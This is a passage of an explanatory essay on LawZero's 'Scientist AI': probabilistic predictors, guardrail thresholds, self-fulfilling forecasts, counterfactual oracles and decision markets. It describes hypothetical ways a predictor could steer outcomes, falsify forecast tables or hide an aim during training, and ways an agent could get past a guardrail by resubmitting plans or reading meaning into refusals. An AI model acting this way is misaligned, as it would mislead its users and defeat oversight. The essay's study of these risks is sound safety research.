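The Predictor takes a statement, along with any conditions, and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for which words come next, so it can assign a high probability to a false sentence.

Training aims at the Bayesian *posterior*, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs and the data. Suppose that one in ten dams of this type has a leaking foundation, and that the three records are this likely with and without a leak:

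| Record | Chance if the dam leaks | Chance if it doesn't | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer says it leaks | 0.60 | 0.10 | × 6 |
| The board says it doesn't | 0.70 | 0.95 | × 0.74 |
| The gauge shows a high flow | 0.90 | 0.15 | × 6 |

The odds of a leak start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by all three factors gives about 2.9 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent. The board's denial makes little difference because the board would probably deny a leak whether or not there was one. The calculation assumes that the records are independent of one another once it is known whether the dam leaks.

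No computer could work out the exact posterior for a general predictor, because it would have to weigh every possible causal model of the world against all the data. The Predictor is therefore a neural network that approximates the posterior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the starting beliefs and the data, not on what the answer would bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong, for instance if the data are misleading or too limited.

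Training scores the Predictor only against fixed records, a method LawZero calls consequence-invariant training. The finished Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it would answer a later question about evacuation routes without any record of this one, unless the surrounding program supplied one.

### Intermediate statements

The network's first estimate may leave out something important, so a second learned component, the *Explainer*, generates intermediate statements relevant to the question, and the Predictor scores them. The system can then average over several sets of these statements to get a better answer.

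For the resident's question, the Explainer might propose "The tunnel gauge was faulty in March". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 30 per cent. If the gauge was faulty, its reading is worthless and the other evidence puts the chance of a leak at 33 per cent. If it was working, the chance is 75 per cent. The average is

0.3 × 33 + 0.7 × 75 ≈ 62 per cent.

The system can return the intermediate statements along with the answer. The resident would then see how much depends on the gauge, and she could ask the board to test it.

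During training, the Explainer must also include any claim found in a record among the possible explanations for that record. To account for the engineer's interview, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the dam leaks and the probability that he has a grudge against the board. Most human writing consists of communication acts, so without this rule the Predictor would get little training on factual statements outside fields that produce measurements and proofs.

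Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator judges them fairly, much as a mathematician can check a proof by someone she doesn't trust.

But a probability estimate is easier to distort than a proof, because it can depend on which considerations are raised. If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, splitting the question by any intermediate statement would leave the answer unchanged. In the example, the answer fell from 75 to 62 per cent because the first estimate had ignored the chance of a faulty gauge. An Explainer that raised only the doubts about one side could therefore push an imperfect Predictor's answers towards the other, even if the Predictor scored each statement fairly. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities,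 so this effect should shrink as the Predictor improves.

### Releasing or withholding the answer

The scaffold controls whether the resident sees the 62 per cent. Its main check is the guardrail, which queries the Predictor for the probability of some harm, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The designers choose the harm in advance and describe it in ordinary language. If releasing a forecast would affect the event it predicts, the scaffold also searches for a figure that would still be correct after its release.

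The guardrail compares the two risks as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the scaffold withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ threshold.

Suppose the designers want to prevent sabotage, and news of a weak foundation might attract saboteurs. The Predictor estimates a 0.02 chance of sabotage if the answer is released and a 0.01 chance if it isn't. The log-odds are −3.89 and −4.60, a difference of about 0.70. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so with that threshold the scaffold returns the symbol *noprediction* instead of the answer.

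A threshold of 0.5 allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.65. The rule therefore responds to relative changes in risk, and this has some odd results:

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Release |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | None | Release |

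The rule blocks an answer that adds one in a million to the risk and releases one that adds ten percentage points. A designer could fix this by adding a limit on the absolute increase.

The last row repeats the resident's question but counts the failure of the dam for any reason as the harm. If the answer stays secret, the board ignores the leak and the dam has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the answer comes out, the board makes repairs and the chance falls to 3 per cent. The resident therefore gets her answer if the designers choose dam failure as the harm, but not if they choose only sabotage. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the choice of harm a very difficult question and leave it to people. They also say that their rule assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding is dangerous need a separate analysis.

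Small increases in risk can add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of sabotage by 0.4 would all pass, but together they could raise its probability from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. The design therefore has a second threshold for the total risk from all answers. One way to enforce it would be a running budget that each release draws on, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave most of the details to future work.

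A refusal can also reveal information. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but it also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns *noprediction*. If the scaffold blocks only recipes that are likely to work, the user can infer from the refusal that this one probably does. The guardrail's rule handles this badly because it compares the risk of answering with the risk of refusing. If the refusal itself led to a 28 per cent chance of harm, releasing the answer would add only 0.10 to the log-odds of harm, too little for the scaffold to block it. To keep refusals from revealing answers, designers might have to make the scaffold refuse whole categories of question, whatever the answer.

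The guardrail makes the system slightly more than a predictor. The system now chooses between giving a number and refusing based on the consequences of each, as an agent does. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept this and call the guardrailed Predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They require every choice outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. An auditor could read the definition of sabotage, the threshold of 0.5 and the code that applies them. But the decision also depends on the figures 0.02 and 0.01, which come from a neural network that nobody can read in the same way.

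### Which questions may people ask?

People could misuse even a system that has no goals. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that access to the Scientist AI would need to be restricted and regulated, but they were optimistic that two limits might be enough to make a public version safe. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", meaning the factual syntax, and they could not ask how agents would behave. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out such questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

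Fact mode would prevent users from asking the system to write as a particular person would. That would rule out the kind of imitation that *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends, in which the model predicts what skilled researchers would write.

The ban on questions about agents would make the system much less useful. The resident could still ask whether the foundation leaks, and an operator could ask how likely a flood is under each gate setting. But nobody could ask how the board will vote on repairs, or how many families will leave after a warning. Read strictly, the ban also covers elections, most economic forecasts and the spread of an epidemic, since these depend on what people do. Users also couldn't ask what another AI system is likely to do. The guardrail has to predict how people will react to an answer, so the ban can apply only to questions from users, not to those the system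 asks internally.

The two limits would also miss some dangerous questions. A would-be poisoner could leave out the chemist and ask whether certain steps produce a toxin. That is a question about facts, so only the harm filter could block it. Questions from the script that operates the gate would also pass, because they are only about what would happen under each setting.

### What LawZero has built

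Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, and Mila, Quebec's AI institute, incubated it. Its initial funding was US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports $40 million from philanthropic backers, presumably in Canadian dollars. The total had passed US$35 million by August, when LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation.

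In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

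So far, LawZero has published much more theory than evidence of a working system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe contextualisation "solely at the level of requirements" and do not provide a finished algorithm. They define the Predictor, the Explainer and the guardrail mathematically and prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the bound depends on assumptions that nobody has yet confirmed. Their future work includes testing contextualisation and finding an efficient way to approximate the posterior, which is the Predictor's only function.

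In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating each component as it went along. In late November, LawZero's *Research* page still listed no tests of a Predictor. Its one experimental paper is about existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one of several sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is being trained, but the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI. The page also omits the July 2026 paper on the design, so LawZero may have run other tests it doesn't list. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

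### Will it work, and will it come in time?

The design depends heavily on contextualisation, which could fail even if the pipeline labels every record correctly. The Predictor might learn that "the dam leaks", in factual syntax, means roughly "respected sources say the dam leaks". The two meanings would lead to the same answer in most training cases, and to different answers only where the respected sources are wrong.

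Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that the system should arrive at the intended meaning because one fact can explain many records. A real leak would explain the engineer's interview, the gauge reading, a damp patch in a photograph and next year's repair bill. A wrong meaning might fit some of these records but generally not all of them. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing the system's answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements, and to the same claim in factual and communication-act form.

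These tests would detect a Predictor that contradicts itself, but one that consistently repeated expert opinion might pass many of them. A harder test would use questions that most experts got wrong until new evidence settled them, and would train the Predictor only on records from before that evidence appeared.

Cost is another problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want the Predictor to learn only from contextualised data, so LawZero could not start from an existing language model. It would have to pay for a full training run as well as for contextualising an enormous body of text. Even C$300 million is small compared with the budgets of the companies whose agents LawZero wants to check. The researchers argue that the Predictor could in principle match a language model at prediction with the same architecture, data and computing power, because contextualisation adds information and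 removes none. They describe this as an engineering requirement and have not shown it in practice.

Running the system may be less of an obstacle. Suppose the Explainer proposes 20 sets of five statements for a question. The Predictor has to score 100 statements and then answer the question 20 times, for a total of 120 runs. If each of the guardrail's two risk estimates also needs 120 runs, one released answer takes 360 runs, plus the computation needed to write the statements. But a chatbot also runs its network hundreds of times to write a long answer.

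LawZero also has yet to show a working product, while companies already sell agents to millions of people. It plans to use the Scientist AI first as a guardrail for agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so it would not have to persuade anyone to give up agents. But a guardrail has to understand a situation about as well as the agent it checks. A Predictor that is a few years behind might miss the danger in a stronger agent's plan, or block so many harmless actions that customers turn it off.

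A quicker option would be to train an existing language model further on contextualised data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest this as an experiment that could provide evidence for their approach, but not as a replacement for the full design.

They also discuss the objection that competitive AI systems must run experiments, ask questions and use tools. The Scientist AI has no drive to do so. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions. It does not look for an experiment to decide between them. At the dam, someone could pour dye into the reservoir and see whether it appears in the drainage tunnel. The Predictor would never propose this test, though an engineer could ask it how much each possible result would change the probability of a leak.

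Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do some of this work by searching databases or running simulations. The Predictor may use the results as background for the current question, but it must not learn from them to steer the world through its use of tools. New documents must also be contextualised first.

### Agents built on the Predictor

Bengio and his colleagues also want the Predictor to become part of capable agents. A scaffold could take proposals from an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to reject the dangerous ones. Another scaffold could use the Predictor's forecasts to choose actions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may then be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They have not designed such an agent, and they leave the case for its safety to future work.

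Under this plan, the Predictor still has no stake in what happens if training works as intended, and people can read the scaffold's goals in the code that developers wrote. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in a network. But the plan gives up on having machines only forecast and people decide. An agent at the dam would open the gate by itself, and it would be as vulnerable as the gate script to wrongly entered costs and to the errors that a large search finds.

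The guardrail is also vulnerable to search if an agent can keep submitting plans. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1 per cent of harmful plans, and its errors are independent. An agent that submits 100 versions of a harmful plan then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The scaffold could limit the number of attempts, but this would also restrict an agent that was trying to make its plan safer.

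Developers would also be tempted to improve the agent by training the Predictor on how well the agent performs. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues warn that this would bring back the pressure to choose outputs for their consequences, which the design is supposed to exclude.

Blocking an agent's action is not always safe. During a storm, the town may flood if the dam's gate controller does nothing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that an agent needs a cautious default for when its proposed action is too risky. At the dam, the default might be to return control to the operator, who would need to have stayed in practice at running the gate by hand.

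## What happens when a prediction changes the event it predicts?

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, the Scientist AI's scaffold may find several possible forecasts that would each still be correct after people had seen them. Each would lead to a different future, so choosing a forecast also means choosing a future, which a predictor is not supposed to do.

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if announcing or using it changes the probability of the predicted event. Hudson (2024) gives examples in *Joint Scoring Rules*: inflation forecasts affect what consumers buy, crime forecasts affect where the police go, and mortality forecasts affect who receives care.

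### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, discuss a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, suppose that if the published figure is below 20 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5 per cent. If the figure is 20 per cent or more, many withdraw their savings and the chance is 70 per cent.

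A forecast of 10 per cent would turn out too high, and one of 40 per cent too low. But forecasts of 5 per cent and 70 per cent would each be exactly right if the newspaper published them. Each is a *self-fulfilling forecast*, one that is accurate given that it was issued. It is also called a fixed point, because f(q) = q, where f(q) is the chance of a run after a forecast of q.

Even a system that knew exactly how the bank's depositors would react would find both forecasts accurate, so better information doesn't settle which one to publish. The choice has to depend on something other than accuracy, such as a preference, a rule or an accident of how the system searches for its answer.

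Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the released forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent, the chance that the counter moves up equals that forecast, so every forecast in this range is accurate. Suppose a system forecasts 75 per cent whenever the counter is below 100 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. Starting from zero, the counter will reach 100 after about 200 steps and stay close to it. The system has steered the counter to a target, yet someone who checked its forecasts against the results would find nothing wrong.

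### Scores favour predictable futures

Developers often score forecasts by *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. A self-fulfilling forecast of q has an expected log loss of

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

This is about 0.20 at 5 per cent and 0.61 at 70 per cent. Selecting a system for the score its published forecasts achieve will move it towards forecasting 5 per cent, and the bank will probably survive.

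A second bank might have self-fulfilling forecasts of 30 and 98 per cent. The expected losses are 0.61 and 0.10, so the same selection moves the system towards the run. The score is better for whichever future is easier to predict, good or bad. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the self-fulfilling forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The expected log loss is the same at 10 and 90 per cent, although one means the bank is probably safe and the other means a run is probable.

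*Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since dead people are easier to predict than live ones. People may help bring about a future even if it looks bad to them. A depositor who reads a forecast of 98 per cent is better off withdrawing, even if everyone would be better off if they all stayed calm. Where people can refuse, a forecast can still make itself true by describing a future that looks good to them.

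None of this happens unless something selects forecasts for their realised score. Training on old records does not directly select for this, because the system's forecasts could not have affected those records. Hudson lists several ways this could still happen. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or market competition might keep whichever forecasters did best, as in the population-based training described earlier. Or a system trained on history might start using its influence once its forecasts begin to affect events.

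The last route is hard to rule out by looking at the training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains that historical data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast changed the outcome, or should have changed it but didn't. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its influence into account.

### The best score may go to a wrong forecast

A system that pursues its realised score may not even be accurate. Suppose the chance of a run at a third bank rises smoothly with the forecast:

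f(q) = 0.15 + 0.5q.

Only a forecast of 30 per cent matches the chance of a run that it produces, and its expected log loss is 0.61. A forecast of 10 per cent leads to a real chance of 20 per cent, but its expected loss is only 0.54 because it calms depositors and makes the outcome easier to predict. If the developers use squared error instead, the best-scoring forecast is zero, although the real chance of a run is then 15 per cent.

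Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling unless it lies at the very edge of the range. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that accurate forecasts can also do harm. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of the side effects, so it treats only those with the best survival prospects according to a model. Patients with fast-growing tumours are then denied treatment because their prospects are worse, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

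Suppose that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours used to survive six months, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Without radiotherapy, survival in the first group falls to 20 per cent. The model now distinguishes the two groups better, because its use has harmed the patients it predicted would do badly.

The reverse can happen when doctors use a model to identify people at high risk of a heart attack and give them preventive drugs. If the drugs work, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the model looks less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they study, if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, then it has changed no outcomes and is useless for their decisions. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model or withdraw a helpful one.

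### Forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to score the system only on forecasts that cannot affect anything. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design a *counterfactual oracle*. Each time the oracle answers a question, there is a small chance of an *erasure*, which means nobody sees the answer. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

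The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is to give the probability the event would have if nobody saw the forecast. This stops the oracle from choosing among futures, because its answer can't change the outcome it is scored on.

The drawback is that the answers people read may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learned to forecast 6, and the real profit was then 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling. During training, the error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the published ones.

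It is often good when a warning proves wrong because people acted on it. If a flood forecast turns out too high because the operators read it and opened the gate, the forecast has served its purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risks should be self-negating in this way.

The design has several practical limits:

- **Slow feedback.** If erasures hide one answer in 100, a regulator who asks one question a day gets only three or four scored answers a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to be hidden.
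- **Checkable questions.** An automatic system must be able to score the hidden answers. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody has read the forecast.
- **Second opinions.** After an erasure, users must not put the same question to another oracle. Otherwise the first oracle would predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.
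- **Other predictors.** *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that other AI systems might guess the hidden answer and act on it. The model might also find it so strange for people to ignore a powerful predictor that it suspects a hostile AI has taken over. A random draw makes the situation less strange, but the model could suspect that somebody rigged the draw.

Because of the last problem, *Conditioning Predictive Models* prefers asking about worlds with no powerful AI. It also considers asking only about the past, which a forecast cannot affect. But questions about the past would not help a newspaper that wants to know about next month's bank run.

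An oracle can still influence events if its answers are restricted but not hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, and people always see its choice. Suppose it can say only "run" or "no run", and depositors react to "run" as they would to the higher self-fulfilling forecast and to "no run" as they would to the lower one. At the first bank, "no run" would be right 95 per cent of the time and "run" 70 per cent, so the oracle does best by saying "no run". At the second, "no run" would be right 70 per cent of the time and "run" 98 per cent, so it does best by saying "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that in such cases the oracle determines the outcome more than it describes it.

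### Asking about every possible answer

People who want forecasts for the world they live in can ask the predictor what would happen after each possible forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest putting all training questions in this form, asking for the probability of an event if the system were to answer q, for many values of q. At the first bank, the answers would include these:

| Forecast released | Chance of a run |
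|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 70% |

This treats releasing a forecast as an action, like setting a gate, and the predictor only estimates what would follow. Each row of the table has one correct answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose. Whoever uses the table chooses what to publish.

But the newspaper can publish only one forecast, so we can check only one row against what happens. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem to ensure that the system answers such hypothetical questions accurately.

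Bengio, Richardson and colleagues address part of this problem by treating a released forecast as an *intervention*, something set from outside. In old newspapers, alarming forecasts probably appeared mostly when banks were already in trouble. A model that treated a forecast of 70 per cent as evidence would infer that the bank was weak, and so overestimate the effect of publishing the figure. In a model that treats the forecast as an intervention, publishing it can change what depositors do next, but not how sound the bank already was. The developers could teach this distinction partly with small artificial examples in which forecasts affect outcomes.

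The scaffold then looks for a value of q that satisfies

q = probability of a run if the system releases q.

A self-fulfilling forecast may not exist. At the reservoir, suppose operators respond to any flood forecast of 10 per cent or more. A forecast below 10 per cent leaves the chance of a flood at 19 per cent, and any other forecast reduces it to 5 per cent, so no forecast is accurate. This can happen only because the operators' response changes abruptly at 10 per cent. If the chance of a flood changed continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would be self-fulfilling.

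Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release the figure with the smallest error. In whole percentages, this is 10 per cent, which is five points too high. The operators open the gate and the town is fairly safe. But minimising the error can also suppress a useful warning. If operators responded only to forecasts of 16 per cent or more, the smallest error would be at 15 per cent, four points too low, so they would do nothing and the chance of a flood would stay at 19 per cent.

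### Rules for choosing a forecast

When several forecasts are self-fulfilling, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold's audited rules. One rule they consider acceptable is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences, which is to pick the forecast that "commits the least about the future". One natural reading is that the system should pick the forecast that leaves the most uncertainty. Here is what different rules would publish:

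| Rule | First bank (5% or 70%) | Second bank (30% or 98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected log loss | 5% | 98% |
| Least commitment | 70% | 30% |
| Lowest chance of a run | 5% | 30% |

The least-commitment rule leads to the opposite choice from the score. It works well for the counter, where it would always forecast 50 per cent and let the counter wander. It also avoids the near-certain run at the second bank. But at the first bank it selects a forecast of 70 per cent, which makes a run 14 times as likely as the other accurate forecast would. The rule selects forecasts without regard to whether they cause runs, but depositors still lose access to their money when a run happens.

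The result also depends on what counts as "the future". A run on one bank could leave it unclear which other banks will fail and how the government will respond. If the rule measures uncertainty about the whole economy, even the 98 per cent forecast might leave more uncertainty than the 30 per cent one.

Another possible rule is to publish the self-fulfilling forecast closest to what would happen without any forecast. If depositors would stay calm without one, this rule gives 5 per cent at the first bank. The rule keeps the system's influence small, but it also preserves whatever was going to happen anyway, including a run that a calming forecast could have prevented.

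Choosing the lowest chance of a run seems the most sensible rule for these two banks. But it requires people to decide that a run is the harm to avoid, and a regulator might sometimes prefer a bad bank to fail quickly. An explicit rule takes the choice out of the predictor and lets people argue about it, but the combined system still chooses a future.

Such a rule also depends on the accuracy of the table it uses. Suppose a flaw in training left the predictor with a tendency to improve its realised score. At the second bank, it could falsely report that a forecast of 30 per cent would lead to a 50 per cent chance of a run. The scaffold would then find only one self-fulfilling forecast, 98 per cent, and publish it. Nobody would discover the false entry, because the newspaper would never publish the 30 per cent forecast. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent such a tendency.

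### Changing how forecasts are scored

If a system does learn from the results of its published forecasts, its developers could try to find a score that makes honesty the best strategy. A *strictly proper scoring rule*, such as log loss or squared error, does this when forecasts don't affect the outcome, because the forecaster then gets its best expected score only by reporting the probabilities it actually believes.

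Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable scoring rule can also keep errors as small as the designers like when forecasts influence the outcome, if there are only two possible outcomes and the influence has a known limit. But the rule has to penalize errors of the same size very differently at different probabilities. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast can move the real chance by up to half a point, and the designers want errors below one point. The rule used in the proof then penalizes a small error near 67 per cent about 65 times as heavily as the same error near 50 per cent. If the designers halve the permitted error, the ratio rises to about 4,200. A system trained on such a score might be much less accurate at some probabilities than at others.

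With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. With two outcomes, the repaired rule improves accuracy but still leaves the AI a choice among futures. If several forecasts are self-fulfilling, either the highest or the lowest still gets the best score.

Another approach changes the training procedure. After each forecast, the developers observe the outcome and adjust the system as if its forecast had not affected the outcome. This rewards the system for matching events but not for influencing them. If the process settles, it settles on a self-fulfilling forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with self-fulfilling forecasts at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. A system that repeatedly replaces its forecast with the resulting probability will drift down to 10 per cent if it starts at 50, but up to 90 per cent if it starts at 65.

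The starting point therefore determines whether there is a run. The predictor is not pursuing either future, which removes the pressure towards predictable worlds, but nobody else has deliberately chosen between the two futures. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that developers can accidentally restore that pressure if they keep whichever training method has the best total score, much as population-based training did.

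### Forecasts for a decision-maker

Sometimes a forecast affects events only through one person's decision. That person can ask what would happen under each option and then choose. Economists have studied this arrangement as *decision markets*, in which traders or experts forecast the results of possible decisions and are paid according to their accuracy.

Hudson describes a problem that Othman and Sandholm identified in 2010. Suppose a regulator wants a troubled bank to survive. The bank has a 50 per cent chance if she lends to it and a 25 per cent chance if she does nothing. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, she makes the loan, and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.69. If the forecaster instead reports that the loan would give the bank only a 20 per cent chance, she does nothing. The false figure is then never tested, and the forecaster is scored only on its honest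 figure of 25 per cent, which lowers its expected loss to 0.56.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this for a single forecaster if the regulator always takes the option that looks best. She could choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but then she would have to be willing to take even terrible options occasionally. She could also reward the forecaster according to how much she likes the result, but then she would have to write down what she wants, and the forecaster would have a stake in the outcome.

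Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much it outperforms the others. Suppose one forecaster gives the false 20 per cent figure for the loan and the other gives the true 50 per cent. The regulator uses the more favourable forecast for each option, so she makes the loan. The dishonest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.92 and the honest one 0.69, so the dishonest one is 0.22 behind. If both gave the false figure, either could gain by switching to the truth. Neither forecaster gains by steering the regulator towards a more predictable option, because that makes forecasting equally easy for both.

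Hudson proves that with this competition the regulator gets her preferred option whenever the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes alike must be zero-sum (one forecaster's gain is always another's loss), so developers are unlikely to get this kind of honesty by accident.

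To test the idea, Hudson trained neural networks in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately rewarded them for influencing the user's choice. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the action the user chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's benefit stopped improving early. Competition kept both accuracy and the user's benefit rising, and it reduced manipulation that a network had already learned.

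The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but real ones would not. The scheme also gives forecasters only weak incentives to be honest about options the regulator doesn't choose, although some randomness in her decision can strengthen them. The options also need to be specific, because if "make a loan" leaves the amount open, the forecasts can still influence how much she lends.

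This remedy leaves the choice to a person, as in the original idea of a predictor. But it works only if her decision is the only way the forecasts affect the outcome. If they leak to the newspaper, thousands of depositors will also react, and the options she asked about don't include their reactions. She could make releasing the forecast part of each option, but then she would have to decide which forecast the public should see.

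## Could training give a predictor goals of its own?

A predictor that preferred one future could falsify its forecasts to bring that future about, even if people decide which forecasts to publish. Few developers would build in such a preference on purpose, but training adjusts a network in a huge number of small steps that nobody checks individually, so a preference could appear by accident.

### Why the best predictor might have aims

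Training scores a network on its answers, so it can reinforce any internal process that produces good ones. A general predictor that answers questions about floods, elections and diseases could learn separate rules for each subject, or it could learn one procedure for all of them. That procedure would pursue the aim of finding the answer by working out which facts would help and concentrating on those. It might do better on unfamiliar questions and take up less of the network. But a network with machinery for pursuing aims, which researchers call an *inner optimiser*, can end up with an aim nobody intended.

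The reservoir network might aim to make accurate forecasts. It would then do what its developers wanted during training. After deployment, it might find that it could also improve its accuracy by frightening operators into leaving the gate alone, which makes the river easier to predict. Or the network might have an aim unrelated to forecasting, such as keeping the reservoir full. If it had worked out that developers alter or discard inaccurate networks, it would forecast accurately in training and understate the flood risk after deployment.

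On old records, both networks could give the same answers as a network with no aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case of this kind, in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

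Training a predictor on fixed records doesn't reward it for influencing the world, since no forecast can change last year's gauge readings. But it also creates no pressure to remove a goal that would make a difference only after deployment.

However, having an aim may make a predictor less efficient. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an online essay about what reinforcement learning selects for, argued that training should not produce a general motive if it is merely added to the skills a network already needs. A network with the aim of keeping a reservoir full still has to forecast floods, and also has to work out why accurate forecasts serve that aim. The extra reasoning uses capacity that could have gone into forecasting. But the same commenter expected training to favor a general motive if it replaced many separate skills and used less capacity than they did. The dispute is therefore about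 whether aims save a predictor more capacity than they use.

### Training without consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turn the reply about fixed records into a rule for developers. In *consequence-invariant training*, nothing may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The rule applies to the training score, the way the network updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. It covers predicted or hoped-for consequences as well as observed ones.

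| What the developers do | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| Score flood forecasts against last year's gauge records | Yes |
| Train the network to estimate how operators would react to a forecast of 70 per cent | Yes |
| Keep the saved version with the lowest error on a fixed set of records | Yes |
| Keep the saved version whose published forecasts proved most accurate | No |
| Keep the saved version whose forecasts led to the fewest floods | No |
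| Add this year's records to the data for a new training run | Yes |

The rule excludes even a preference for fewer floods, because training that selects for good effects still teaches a network to choose its answers for their effects. The rule would be hard to follow strictly. If the town flooded while a new version was in use, the water board would want to go back to the old one, which would mean selecting a predictor by its effects.

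One way to follow the rule is to let information flow in only one direction during training. The network learns from the records alone how rain, soil and the river behave, then uses this knowledge to answer questions about the future. If an answer doesn't follow from that knowledge, training is allowed to correct the answer but not the beliefs about the soil. Otherwise, the network could adopt a false belief about the soil because of the forecasts it leads to. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this method satisfies the mathematical version of their rule.

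### Relabelling the future

The mathematical version is about what would change if two equally likely futures swapped places. Suppose the dam has two identical gates, A and B, and the water board will toss a coin next month to decide which one to inspect. Now swap heads with tails in every possible future, and swap gate A with gate B in everything that follows from the toss. The past stays the same, and each event is exactly as likely as the one that replaces it.

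Bengio, Richardson and colleagues consider every one-to-one relabelling of possible worlds, written σ, that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. They use these relabellings to define three kinds of consequence-invariance:

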